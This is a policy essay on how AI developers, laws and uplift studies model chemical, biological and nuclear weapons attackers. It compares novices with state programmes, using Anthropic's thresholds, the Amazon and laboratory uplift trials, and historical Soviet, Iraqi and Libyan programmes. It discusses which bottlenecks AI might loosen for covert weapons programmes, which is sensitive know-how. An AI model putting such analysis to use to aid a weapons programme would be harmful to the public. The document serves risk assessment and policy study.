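Version 3.3, which took effect on 26 May 2026, changed the test from how much a model would help to whether it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that Anthropic regards as the main barrier to new chemical and biological weapons. The model would have to enable a well-resourced team to complete the whole process, from designing the agent to deploying it. With only the best AI models of 2023, the team would have needed one of a small number of world-leading specialists (Anthropic gives hundreds as an example) to do this.

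On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it had revised the threshold to follow the threat of concern more closely. Two days after the revision, in the system card for Claude Opus 4.8, a document about the model's abilities and risks, the company called the change a clarification of what it had intended before. It added that its earlier arguments for placing models below the threshold would also hold under the new wording.

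*Claude Opus 4.8*, a LessWrong critique of the system card, treats the change as a weakening and calls the new test strictly harder to meet. It argues that lacking top specialists is only one of many barriers, and that a well-funded state might have a chance with second-tier virologists. It also questions why one team should have to manage every step. A second critique, *Construct Validity of Claude Opus 4.8's System Card*, doubts that Anthropic should have skipped new evaluations for this model after rewriting the threshold.

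The critics are right that a model must now be more capable to cross the threshold, but "strictly harder" slightly overstates the change because the required level of harm fell. A model that could replace the specialists needed for a weapon about as deadly as COVID-19 would cross the new threshold, but it might not have crossed the old one, which required far greater damage.

Anthropic's claim about its earlier arguments holds for at least one important case. It had placed an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, below the threshold because the model was weak at open-ended scientific reasoning, strategic judgement and choosing between hypotheses. Those weaknesses would hold a team back under either wording. But the two wordings are not equivalent, and a stronger model could cross the threshold under one but not the other.

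### Whether a state programme still fits

A threshold describes a model's capabilities, so once a model crosses it, the safeguards apply to everyone who opens an account, including a government ministry. The type of attacker a company has in mind when it sets the threshold affects when the safeguards take effect, how strong they are, and what the company tries to measure beforehand.

Anthropic's example of a well-resourced team is a programme with millions of dollars and support from recent doctoral graduates of leading universities. Anthropic says it means teams that would be realistic for threat actors. The July revision did not change this threshold.

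The funded group, with 5 million dollars and four trained scientists, nearly fits that description. The proxy fits it easily, and the wording applies regardless of who pays for its laboratory. The novice lacks both the money and the colleagues.

The state laboratory has far more than the required resources, and the text does not exclude governments. How useful the threshold is for assessing the laboratory depends on whom it already employs. If its biologists are competent but none is world-class, the model could supply the missing expertise, and the new test covers this case well. A second-tier state programme could therefore still meet the description.

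A laboratory that already has such specialists does not need a model to replace them, but it might use one to work faster or to limit how many people know about the work. A substantial speed-up counted as uplift under version 2.1, but under version 3.4 a model could halve the time such a laboratory needs and still remain below the threshold.

Anthropic's thresholds also fit poorly with state programmes that make known weapons. The Soviet Union produced anthrax and smallpox for military use while it was a party to the Biological Weapons Convention. Anthropic's novel-weapons threshold would not cover help with such a programme, because neither disease was new. Its threshold for non-novel weapons covers both agents but assumes users with basic technical backgrounds. The resulting safeguards might well block a state laboratory's questions too, but a finding about less skilled users would not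 show how much the model could have helped the laboratory.

### What Anthropic has found

Anthropic calls its two weapons thresholds CB-1, for non-novel weapons, and CB-2, for novel ones. It treats its recent leading models as having crossed CB-1 and has so far placed them below CB-2.

In May 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.8 could give specific, usable information and might save even experts substantial time. It considered the risk of catastrophe from CB-1 abilities very low but not negligible with its protections in place. It placed Opus 4.8 below CB-2 mainly because the model was less capable than Mythos Preview, which it had already placed below CB-2. For the same reason, it ran only automated tests and did not use expert testers or trials with human users.

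Some of those tests compared the model with professionals. In one, the company Dyno Therapeutics gave Opus 4.8 an RNA sequence modelling and design problem that it had also given to 57 people from the upper end of the American job market in machine learning for biology. Opus 4.8 beat the 90th percentile of these people at predicting how sequences would perform, but its average result at designing new ones did not exceed the 75th percentile. Anthropic regards the skill tested as necessary but insufficient for designing new biological sequences, so a high score would have been cause for concern without proving that the model could design them.

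Anthropic thought the model gave limited uplift to attackers who could not otherwise develop such weapons, but it did not know how much the model might speed up attackers who already had expertise. The company repeated both points for Claude Sonnet 5. Any established state weapons programme is in the second group, so the uncertainty is about the kind of help that CB-2 no longer covers.

The closest decision came in June 2026, with the system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two forms of the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic judged that the model did not cross CB-2 but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors. In its launch announcement for Fable 5, Anthropic said the model has classifiers because of the risk of uplift to malicious actors,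 and admitted that they sometimes block harmless requests.

The February threshold, in version 3.0, was whether a model could significantly help threat actors, such as moderately resourced teams backed by experts. In June, Anthropic concluded that the unprotected Mythos 5 model could significantly help well-resourced threat actors. Whether it would have crossed the old threshold therefore depends on whether it could help with weapons far worse than COVID-19, and the summary of the finding does not say if it could.

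Crossing CB-2 would have changed Anthropic's own plans fairly little. The company would have had to extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to the most likely routes to a novel weapon, identify the most worrying routes and share recommendations with policymakers. The main effect might have been on governments, which would have had a public statement that a commercial model could replace some of the world's leading weapons-relevant experts.

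In July, Anthropic again placed a new model, Claude Opus 5, at CB-1 but not CB-2. In September it released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes as two configurations of its most capable model. According to an outside review, MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, Anthropic used several automated evaluations and several involving people, and concluded that Mythos 5.1 could not replace the relevant specialised expertise. MCNAIR says the assessment covered both whether the model could replace expert researchers and whether it could meaningfully accelerate their work. If so, Anthropic's testers are considering speed even though it is not part of the threshold.

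### Weapons research as automated research

Another part of Anthropic's policy still covers state-backed users. One threshold concerns AI systems that could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields where fast progress could threaten international security or upset the balance of power. Anthropic lists energy, robotics, weapons development and AI as examples. For models at this level, it recommends that developers show that no users, "including those backed by top-tier states", would become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm.

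This threshold describes the state laboratory better than either weapons threshold. It includes acceleration, assumes a large and excellent staff, and covers weapons development, which could include nuclear warheads. But Anthropic currently evaluates only AI research. It considers the threshold crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles and automation is plausibly a major reason. Neither test measures a model's value to a warhead designer.

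Anthropic argues that AI research probably suits current systems best and is easier to assess than other fields. It adds that automated AI research could speed up AI so much that the other dangers would follow quickly. This threshold is a reasonable early warning if AI research is automated first. However, a government might get a great deal of help with one narrow part of a weapons project from a model that is far from able to replace Anthropic's staff, and the threshold would not detect this.

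### Why developers start with novices

In version 2.1, Anthropic justified its lower threshold by arguing that a model that helped anyone with a basic technical education could greatly increase the number of actors able to cause such damage. The company saw no clear reason to expect defences to improve at the same rate. It used the same reasoning in its later notes on security, where it described the danger as large numbers of users having access to an unguarded model, most likely through a universal jailbreak (a method of getting past the safeguards that works for almost any question).

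A small number of capable attackers can matter as much as a large number of weak ones. In an invented example, a model raises the chance of success for each of 1,000 would-be terrorists from 0.01% to 0.1%, which adds 0.9 expected successes. The same model raises the chance for each of ten state programmes from 50% to 60%, which adds one. The state programmes would probably also make more of the weapon.

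Developers can also argue that novices have the most to gain. This argument is good for textbook knowledge and problems that experts have already solved, but weaker for harder tasks such as new designs, where experts may gain more. Anthropic's own remark about saving experts time supports this.

The best reason for worrying about private attackers is probably that they are harder to deter than governments. A terrorist who expects to die does not have the territory, cities and trade that a government could lose. But deterrence does more to stop a government from using a weapon than from developing one in secret, particularly under the biological convention, which has no inspectors. It also does not prevent accidents. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a Soviet military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat.

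A company can filter novices' questions and close their accounts, and Anthropic reports that it introduced ASL-3 at a reasonable cost. A determined government is much harder for one company to stop. That is a fair reason to promise less protection against states, but not to skip measuring how much a model would help them. A developer can publish a finding even if it cannot act on it alone, and other governments might want to know.

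### California and the European Union

The companies no longer write these rules entirely on their own. California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of the most capable models to publish a framework for catastrophic risks and follow it. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they meet the AI Act's duties for models with systemic risk.

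Senate Bill 53 defines its weapons risk without specifying an attacker. A risk is catastrophic if a model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars in damage, in a single incident. One way a model could do this is by giving "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon. A novice, a proxy or a foreign state laboratory could receive such assistance.

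The statute's definition of catastrophic risk excludes the lawful activity of only one government, the United States federal government. If an American nuclear weapons laboratory lawfully uses a model to work on a warhead, the developer need not treat this as a catastrophic risk. The same work by a foreign laboratory would not be exempt.

The statutory level of harm is also far below Anthropic's for novel weapons. COVID-19 has caused about seven million reported deaths, 140,000 times the Californian figure. In its policy, Anthropic says it uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning and addresses statutory definitions in separate compliance documents. A model could therefore pose a catastrophic risk under Californian law and still be well below CB-2.

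The European code comes closer to describing two kinds of attacker. It requires developers to assess the risk of significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors in the design, acquisition or use of CBRN weapons, which applies to novices. They must also assess the risk of significantly increasing the impact that such actors could achieve, which could apply to an attacker already past those barriers, such as a state laboratory.

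Both sets of rules still leave the detailed thresholds to the companies. A developer in California decides what abilities would make a risk catastrophic and must explain how it assesses them. A signatory of the European code sets its own risk tiers and criteria for accepting them. Either developer could choose the novice as its test case, although the signatory would have to explain how it dealt with increased impact. The AI Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it would not govern a state laboratory's own weapons system, even if the model inside it came from a company that had signed the code.

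## How uplift studies model the attacker

In an uplift study, researchers give some participants a model and others only ordinary tools, then compare how well the two groups do. A developer whose test case is a novice attacker has to recruit people to represent that attacker. The kind of attacker the researchers have in mind affects the result at every stage, from who may take part to how big a difference counts as worrying.

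### Amazon's lone extremist

Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, describe a study of a model before its release, which they carried out for Amazon. They invited more than 7,000 people, of whom over 2,000 registered, and ended up with 527 usable participants, whom they also call red teams. (The group sizes in their results add up to 531.)

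Amazon required participants in its chemical and biological tests to have taken at least one college-level course in a relevant subject, but not to have completed a major or minor in it. Its nuclear test had no minimum and allowed at most two courses in nuclear science. A chemistry graduate fits Anthropic's description of an attacker with a basic technical background but would have been excluded from Amazon's chemical test.

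Each participant received a profile, about a page long, of the attacker's life and radicalisation. In three of the four tests, he was a lone extremist from the "incel" (involuntary celibate) movement with $7,500 and a plan to harm at least 100 people at a public event. The researchers thought this ideology a poor fit for nuclear weapons, so the nuclear test used a black-market smuggler with apocalyptic beliefs and $75,000. He had to acquire material for one weapon and get it across a border, but did not have to design the weapon. The nuclear test therefore did not measure whether a model could help a government's warhead designers.

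On the first day, one group planned an attack with the model while two groups had only the internet and a search engine. One of the search-only groups returned for a second day to improve its plans with the model. The researchers could measure how much the model helped people write a plan from scratch, which they call generative uplift, and how much it helped them improve an existing plan, which they call revisionist uplift. The measure of revisionist uplift may include improvements people would have made without the model, because the returning group also had four more hours and no group spent that extra time revising without it.

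Sixty-seven specialists graded the plans without knowing which participants had used the model. Technical experts rated each stage for accuracy, completeness and chance of success, while experts on terrorism and organised crime estimated whether the attacker would evade the police and carry out the practical steps. Each plan received four to six sets of ratings.

Amazon counted uplift as "material" only if the difference in a score was statistically significant, after a correction for the number of comparisons, and was at least 10% of the scale. Both conditions had to hold for new plans and for revised ones. On a scale of probabilities, 10% of the scale is ten percentage points, so a rise from 5% to 14% would not count even though the chance of success had nearly tripled. The test is a sensible way to screen out trivial improvements in a plan, but it is poor at detecting small changes in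 the risk of a rare disaster.

The table gives the main results. The chance of delivery is the lower of the technical and operational expert panels' average estimates for plans made with the model's help.

| Weapon | Share of plans with expert-level instruction | Chance of delivery | Bar set from past cases | Material uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 69% | 11% | 55% | No |
| Biological | 19% | 7% | 26% | No |
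| Radiological | 68% | 23% | 7% | Yes |
| Nuclear (smuggling of material) | 26% | 8% | 17% | No |

Only the radiological plans showed material uplift, and none of the three treaties bans radiological weapons as a class. For chemical weapons, the model's instruction was often as good as that of an experienced lecturer with a doctorate, but these users' plans were not materially better than those that people made with a search engine.

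Gupta and colleagues based the bars in the table on a database of past incidents involving non-state actors, using the share of plotters who meant to release an agent and did so. For chemical plots it was 214 out of 387, or about 55%. For radiological plots it was only three out of 42, so the bar was much lower, and the radiological plans' 23% would have failed the biological test. The finding of material uplift does not depend on these bars. Some of the historical data are very sparse. No biological plot in the database had caused 100 casualties, so the researchers based their bar for mass casualties on four plots that had caused at least ten. The comparison excludes government weapons programmes, which have produced such weapons by the tonne.

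Amazon then trained the model not to give the kinds of help the study had found, and updated its content filter. When it retested the model by the same criteria, the model no longer exceeded the thresholds. This is good evidence that the changes worked against the attacker in the scenario, but they may work less well against a physicist who knows which harmless-looking questions to ask.

### Why Amazon excluded skilled users

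Gupta and colleagues say in an appendix that they set a ceiling on expertise because people with medium or high skill can already plan or carry out such attacks without a model, and that including them would confuse existing ability with uplift and inflate the measured effect. They add that most companies' frameworks are about people whom a model would newly enable, and that results for experts would not inform release decisions.

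The argument that using chemists as participants inflated the measured uplift is weak because the study had a control group. Uplift is the difference between the groups, so what chemists could do with a search engine is subtracted out. If anything, their high starting scores might make the measured uplift too small.

The policy argument is better. Amazon's threshold concerns non-experts, so a study of that threshold should recruit them. But the result then applies only to non-experts. Citing the study as evidence that experts gain little would be circular, because the researchers left experts out on the assumption that they were not the ones who mattered.

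For the chemical, biological and radiological tests, the researchers also excluded people with no scientific training, because such people could not act on a model's instructions and would probably fail at some later step. This is reasonable, but the same logic seems to favour testing trained people, who can act on more of those instructions.

Of the four example actors, only the novice resembles Amazon's attacker, an extremist with $7,500. The funded group has nearly 700 times as much money, and its four scientists would all have been above the ceiling, as would the proxy's specialists. The state laboratory has $200 million a year.

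### A trial at the laboratory bench

Nobody carried out the Amazon plans, so the scores are experts' guesses about what would have happened. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) instead tested people doing laboratory work. They randomly assigned 153 people with very little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. The participants spent eight weeks in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, working without human guidance on tasks that model the steps of making a virus from a known genetic sequence.

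The main measure was whether a person completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without them (6.6%). The difference could easily be due to chance.

The trial may have missed a real benefit to novices. The researchers had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the model group to finish. Because so few did, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked, more people reached the step in the model group than in the internet group. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that a model made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The evidence is therefore consistent with either a modest benefit or none.

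The trial tested models from mid-2025, such as Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3, and developers have since released several stronger generations. This lag is hard to avoid. Writing for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, a researcher who worked on the trial says that in-depth studies often do not fit into commercial release cycles. The trial's results came out six months after its last session.

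Novices do much better with models on biology tasks done entirely on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The novices with models also beat experts on three of the four sets of tasks with expert scores. But those experts had only the internet, so the comparison does not show how much a model would have helped them.

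To explain the gap between on-screen and laboratory results, Hong and colleagues suggest that experts can notice when a model's answer is wrong and ask a better question, while novices often cannot. SecureBio, a non-profit biosecurity organisation, and RAND later analysed the transcripts from the trial. According to Homeland Security News Wire, they found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, so the participants' lack of practical skill was not the only obstacle. This matters for the choice of attacker, because bad advice presumably hinders a trained biologist less, since she is more likely to catch it.

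### How little is known about trained scientists

The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) also raises the possibility that uplift depends on what the user already knows. It cites an OpenAI evaluation of 100 people, half experts and half students, in which GPT-4 gave at most a mild improvement that was not statistically significant. The experts' accuracy rose by 0.88 points out of ten and the students' by 0.25. This is only weak evidence that experts gain more, and GPT-4 is now a very old model.

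Much of the newer evidence comes from Anthropic. No one seems to have published a controlled laboratory trial of uplift to trained scientists, so the existing studies are about written plans.

In April 2026, Anthropic reported a trial in which biologists with doctorate-level training but no background in weapons or defence had up to 16 hours to write a complete procedure for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders checked each procedure for 18 errors, any of which would have made it fail. The 12 people who used Claude Mythos Preview wrote significantly better procedures than the six who had only the internet, but they still made 4.3 of these errors on average, and nobody in either group produced a complete procedure.

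In another exercise, ten biologists used the model to plan a biological catastrophe. Anthropic reported no control group, so the exercise cannot show how much the model contributed. The graders found no plan that was both likely to succeed and one the model had greatly improved. Anthropic also asked more than a dozen specialists for their opinion, and the median view was that the model saved an expert meaningful time. Several thought it helped most with subjects the user knew little about, though one pointed out that people may not notice errors outside their own field.

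Anthropic tested whether the model's output could match that of a top research team. In a footnote, it compares this target to wording in an earlier policy about helping entry-level biologists approximate "the capabilities of a world-class, state-backed bioweapons team". In that wording, the state programme is the standard a less skilled team might reach, and Anthropic did not measure what such a programme would itself gain from the model.

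In September 2026, Anthropic reported another exercise, for Claude Mythos 5.1, that compared plant disease experts with general microbiologists. Two experts and three general microbiologists, all with doctorate-level training, each worked with a specialist in AI models on a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. The expert teams scored slightly higher overall, but the graders could not reliably tell the two groups' submissions apart, and the best general team beat one of the expert teams on every measure. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model.

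This is useful evidence on whether a model can replace a scarce specialist, which is Anthropic's current test for novel weapons, but weak evidence on uplift because every team had the model. In the same round of testing, people who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its errors, while others carried them forward, which suggests that expertise still helps.

The April comparison between Mythos Preview and the internet had 18 participants, while the Hong trial had 153 and Amazon's had 527. None of them worked in conditions like those of a state laboratory, where specialists work together for years, run experiments and can check a model's suggestions against their own unpublished results. The published studies don't show whether sixteen hours with a laptop overstates or understates what a model adds to such a team.

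### From uplift to expected harm

Even a perfect measurement of uplift would not show which attacker matters more, because that also depends on how many attackers there are, how often they try and what happens if they succeed. A simple formula for one class of actor puts these together:

Added yearly harm = number of actors × attempts per actor per year × rise in the chance of success × harm per success

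All the numbers in the following table are invented, and harm is in deaths. For states, an attempt means using the weapon.

| Class of actor | Actors | Attempts per actor per year | Rise in chance of success | Deaths per success | Added deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 200 | 0.05 | 0.005 | 1,000 | 50 |
| States, weaker deterrence | 5 | 0.002 | 0.1 | 100,000 | 100 |
| States, stronger deterrence | 5 | 0.0005 | 0.1 | 100,000 | 25 |

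The 200 novices make ten attempts a year in total. The model raises each attempt's chance of success by half a percentage point, which adds one success every twenty years. Each success kills 1,000 people, so the model adds an average of 50 deaths a year. The five states use a weapon about once a century, and the model adds one success every thousand years. That success kills 100,000 people, so the model adds an average of 100 deaths a year, twice the figure for novices.

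If deterrence is stronger and each state's yearly chance of using the weapon is 0.0005, the states' figure falls to 25, half that of the novices. The two classes are equal at a yearly chance of 0.001 (5 × 0.001 × 0.1 × 100,000 = 50), so states rank above novices only if each state's chance is higher than that.

Uplift studies cannot measure how likely a state is to use a banned weapon. Governments used chemical weapons in the Iran–Iraq war and in Syria, so the chance is not zero, but there are too few cases to tell whether it is one in 500 or one in 2,000. A developer that concentrates on novices because states are deterred may be right, but it is relying on a judgement about international politics rather than on measurements of its model.

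The number of novices who would try is also uncertain. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* attributes the rarity of biological attacks partly to how seldom people with the motive have the expertise and resources. If so, a model that supplies some of the expertise could raise both the number of attempts and the chance that each one succeeds. The formula holds the number of attempts fixed, so it would then give too low a figure for novices.

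The figure for states has a similar problem. Suppose a state's attack already has a 50% chance of success, and a model leaves that chance unchanged but makes the weapon 20% deadlier. At the weaker level of deterrence, the added harm is 5 × 0.002 × 0.5 × 20,000, which is again 100 deaths a year. The formula would give zero because the chance of success has not risen.

Uplift studies can at best estimate only the third term, the rise in the chance of success. The half-point rise for novices in the example is far below Amazon's ten-point threshold for material uplift. A laboratory trial would also be unlikely to detect it, because researchers would need about 31,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 5.5%. A company could therefore truthfully report that it had found no material uplift while the model was adding 50 expected deaths a year.

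### Weapons that nobody uses

The formula counts only harm from use, but a government can break the biological and chemical conventions just by developing or possessing a weapon.

Suppose the state laboratory belongs to a party to the Biological Weapons Convention. A model helps it finish a weapon sooner, and the government stores the weapon but never uses it. Because there are no attempted attacks, the added harm is zero, however much the model helped. But the government breached the convention when it began developing the weapon, and it remains in breach for as long as it keeps the weapon.

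A government that is deterred from using its weapon therefore counts as nearly harmless in the formula, but it still violates the conventions. The other parties have good reasons to object, because a secret weapon can escape from its laboratory, as anthrax did at Sverdlovsk, and a neighbour that suspects the weapon exists may start its own programme. The formula could include terms for accidents and arms races, but the duty under the conventions does not depend on how many people are likely to die.

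A developer studying this kind of breach would need a measure other than expected deaths. It could give trained teams a harmless task of similar difficulty and record how many weeks and people they needed with and without the model. A programme that needs less time and fewer staff is harder for foreign intelligence services to detect, whether or not the government ever intends to use the weapon.

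## What AI could do for a state weapons programme

How much an AI model could help a government depends on what slows weapons programmes down, and the evidence on that predates any AI that could be used for such work. Cross and Carus (2025), in *Is a biological weapons arms race on the horizon*, count only about two dozen countries that have run biological weapons programmes since 1900, and no more than ten at any one time. Most of these programmes had fewer than 100 staff and never possessed an effective weapon.

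### Three programmes from before AI

The Soviet biological programme employed tens of thousands of people and lasted for more than sixty years, so it was not short of money or scientists. It still struggled to reproduce at one site a weapon developed at another. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* describes how a Russian institute designed an anthrax weapon and sent detailed protocols and samples to a plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan. The staff there could not produce the weapon until scientists from the institute came and worked beside them. Adapting the process to the plant took a further three years of experiments. The plant took five years to achieve production, and the weapon it made differed from the original. The plant meant to produce the Soviet smallpox weapon also needed the weapon's designers on site.

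Iraq's biological weapons programme got going in the mid-1980s with a small staff, and by the Gulf War of January 1991 it had filled more than 150 bombs and 25 missile warheads. Iraq had signed the Biological Weapons Convention but did not ratify it until later in 1991. The munitions were crude adaptations of existing ones and would probably have spread their contents badly. Iraq never used them. UN inspectors uncovered the programme slowly. Iraq admitted in July 1995 that it had produced biological agents, but it did not admit putting them into weapons until August, after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law had defected to Jordan.

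Libya tried to buy a nuclear weapons programme from the network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. From the late 1990s, the network sold it uranium enrichment equipment, reportedly for about 100 million dollars, and also gave it plans for a warhead. When Libya gave up the programme in December 2003, much of the equipment was still in crates. Libyan officials told the IAEA that the country had nobody competent to evaluate the warhead documents. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer attributes the failure largely to the weakness of the Libyan state, which had few institutions able to plan or supervise a large technical project.

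### What AI might loosen

Money mattered least in these cases, since the Soviet government spent freely and the other two had oil. A model could save some salaries, but a state laboratory with 200 million dollars a year is unlikely to fail because it lacks a few chemists. The saving would matter more to a poorer government. But software does not replace the uranium or plutonium production plants that take up most of a nuclear programme's budget.

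An AI model does not replace materials. To build a nuclear weapon, a government with an excellent model would still need fissile material, which IAEA inspectors count. Controlling materials protects less against biological programmes, which can begin with very little because biological agents reproduce. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that export controls on equipment force secret programmes to buy from whoever will sell, which leaves engineers with parts that fit together badly and gaps in knowledge that they have to fill by experiment. A model might help with some of that extra work and to that extent weaken export controls, though nobody seems to have tested this.

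Expertise is harder to judge because it includes both explicit knowledge, which can be written in a manual, and tacit knowledge, which is skill that people cannot fully put into words, such as an experienced technician's sense that a culture is going wrong. A model could reduce a programme's need for specialists in explicit knowledge, and could speed up reading, calculation and design. Whether that would bring a weapon much closer depends on how much of the total time those tasks take.

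Suppose, using invented figures, that a programme needs 60 months: 12 for design, 36 to get production working, and 12 for testing and delivery. A model that makes design ten times as fast saves 10.8 months, or 18% of the total. A model that shortens the production stage by a third saves 12 months. Modest help with troubleshooting production would therefore save slightly more time than a much larger improvement in design. Faster design would have saved no time at Stepnogorsk, where the design was already finished.

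A smaller staff would perhaps matter most for secrecy. The Soviet and Iraqi governments both lost secrets when insiders left. Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist who defected to Britain in 1989, revealed how large the Soviet programme was. If each staff member has a one in 1,000 chance each year of exposing a programme, then a programme of 400 people has about an 86% chance of exposure over five years. Halving the staff reduces this to 63%. For a programme of 100 people, halving the staff reduces the chance from 39% to 22%. These figures are also invented, and they assume that people decide independently, but they show why a small programme might value a model that lets it employ fewer people, apart from any scientific insight the model provides.

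Secrecy also makes people worse at their work. In an earlier article, *Barriers to Bioweapons*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley found that clandestine programmes have more organisational problems than open ones because they restrict who may share knowledge with whom. A scientist who may not talk to colleagues in the next building could ask a model instead, which could be a real advantage for covert programmes. But the model would give her only what someone can write down, not a team's shared habits, which Ouagrham-Gormley calls communal knowledge and which tend to disappear when managers split the team up.

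AI could also help a government look for agents outside existing lists, as the OPCW's scientific advisers have warned, though governments have found such agents without AI. Soviet chemists developed the Novichok nerve agents decades before the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules covered any of them. In February 2026, European governments announced that tests showed Russia had used epibatidine, a poison found in the skin of Ecuadorian frogs, on the opposition leader Alexei Navalny, who died in an Arctic prison in 2024. Russia denies killing Navalny. The American think tank FDD (2026) reports that US Secretary of State Marco Rubio called the findings "troubling" and saw no reason to dispute them. Epibatidine is on none of the convention's schedules, and chemists have known about it since the last century.

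A longer list of candidates would be most useful to a security service that wants to kill one person without leaving an obvious trace. Cross and Carus write that security services have run most biological programmes since the Second World War, and that these programmes concentrated on assassination. Such programmes need no bombs and little production capacity, so the obstacles that delayed Stepnogorsk would hinder them less.

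### Which governments would gain

Governments may still gain from AI even though they employ experts, because they do not always have the right experts in the right place. Libya had almost no relevant experts. The Soviet Union had plenty, but those who could make the anthrax weapon were in Russia, while the plant where they were needed was in Kazakhstan. Amazon's researchers left skilled individuals out of their study on the grounds that such people have little to gain from AI, but that argument applies less well to governments.

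Cross and Carus reach a similar conclusion by a better argument. They think most governments have avoided biological weapons because the weapons had little military use, and that scientific progress has not changed this much. The Soviet programme gives them some support, because it had effective munitions but left so little trace of a battlefield doctrine that historians doubt one existed. According to a summary in *Biosecurity 2026* (Graham, Keay and colleagues, 2026), a bibliography for a conference at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, Cross and Carus think AI can lower some barriers, but that real-world testing and delivery are still the biggest bottlenecks.

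Other writers think the weapons themselves may become more useful. Biberman's *The Technologies and International Politics of Genetic Warfare* (2021) argues that AI and synthetic biology solve some of the old problems of turning an agent into a weapon and delivering it. Glenn Cross takes new technology more seriously in the case of China. Mauroni and Cross's *Will China Force a Rethink of Biological Warfare?* (2025) argues that planners are wrong to prepare for an enemy spraying germs over a wide area. They think China could use newer agents on a limited scale in a regional crisis, such as an invasion of Taiwan, and that China's nuclear arsenal would make American threats of retaliation hard to believe.

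The two articles that Cross co-wrote are compatible, since a technology can help one determined government without starting a general arms race. But the disagreement with Biberman is about the facts of testing and delivery, and historical cases cannot settle it. Settling it would take evidence that AI had shortened those stages in comparable lawful work, such as making vaccines or pesticides.

Governments with some competent scientists but few outstanding ones might gain more. Anthropic's former threshold for moderately resourced state programmes seems to have been based on this assumption. Iraq, for example, had enough skill to produce agents and fill warheads but not to make good weapons, so advice on weapons engineering might have helped it considerably. It is less clear how much AI would have helped Libya. A model could have explained the warhead documents to Libyan officials, but they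 would still have needed technicians to assemble the enrichment plant and managers to run it. AI may therefore give the most help to a government that has too few experts to work quickly but enough to use the advice.

Novel agents are harder for smaller states to develop than known ones, though people who worry about these states often worry about novel agents too. Nobody has experience of making or handling a new agent, so a programme has to do more testing, which requires staff, facilities and time. The Soviet Union, which had the richest programme of all, did much of the past work on new agents. AI might help a poor state propose a new agent, but copying an old one would still be easier. Mauroni and Cross's argument concerns China, which is far from poor.

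Ben Ouagrham-Gormley doubts that AI changes much for anyone. She argues that tacit knowledge and management are the real limits for governments and terrorists alike, and that each new technology since the 1980s has led people to predict that weapons would soon need no special skill. In an interview summarised by George Mason University (2024), where she teaches, she also says that knowing how to use biological agents for civilian purposes does not easily turn into knowing how to make weapons, and that AI tools create problems that require new expertise.

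The anthrax case strongly supports Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's argument. The Stepnogorsk staff had official help, complete instructions and the right samples, and still failed until the designers arrived. A model that was only a better instruction manual would not have solved their problem. But there are two difficulties with applying the case to AI. First, a model can answer questions, so unlike a written protocol it can suggest what went wrong and what to try next. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replies that users without the right background cannot tell good suggestions from bad ones, which agrees with the results of the laboratory trial with novices. Second, she accepts that AI may help experts diagnose problems, as long as they check the answers by experiment. A state laboratory has experts and can run experiments, so her argument is much less reassuring about state laboratories than about novices.

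In her cases, poor organisation also delayed programmes more than it stopped them. The Soviet Union got its anthrax weapon, and Iraq filled warheads within about six years despite its crude engineering. If poor organisation usually delays a programme by several years, a tool that recovers one or two of them would matter to a government and its neighbours, even if it never replaced an experienced team. She recommends studying how AI affects scientists' work when they use it in their ordinary experiments. This would be more informative than guessing from old programmes or written tests.

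AI could also affect a state's decision to start a weapons programme. The Carnegie Endowment (2018) asked whether progress in biotechnology might tempt states to revive old programmes or start new ones. Cross and Carus found that influential scientific advisers often promoted programmes because they saw that a weapon was possible in theory, without any deep military reason. An adviser who can show a minister an impressive computer-generated design may be more persuasive, whether or not anyone could build the weapon.

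### The governments now accused

The US State Department reports every year on whether other countries keep their arms control agreements. It counts an effort as a biological warfare programme only if the country's leaders have approved it. The table gives the findings on biological weapons from the department's April 2025 report, which covers 2024 (State Department, 2025).

| Government | American finding | The government's position |
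|---|---|---|
| Russia | Maintains an offensive programme and is in breach | Denies having a programme, and reports "nothing new to declare" on biodefence each year |
| North Korea | Has had biological weapons capabilities since at least the 1960s, and is in breach | Denies having such weapons; reported in 1990 that it had nothing relevant to declare, and has not reported since |
| Iran | Has not abandoned its intention to research and develop agents for offensive purposes | Denies seeking such weapons; has reported "some defensive studies" but no biodefence programme |
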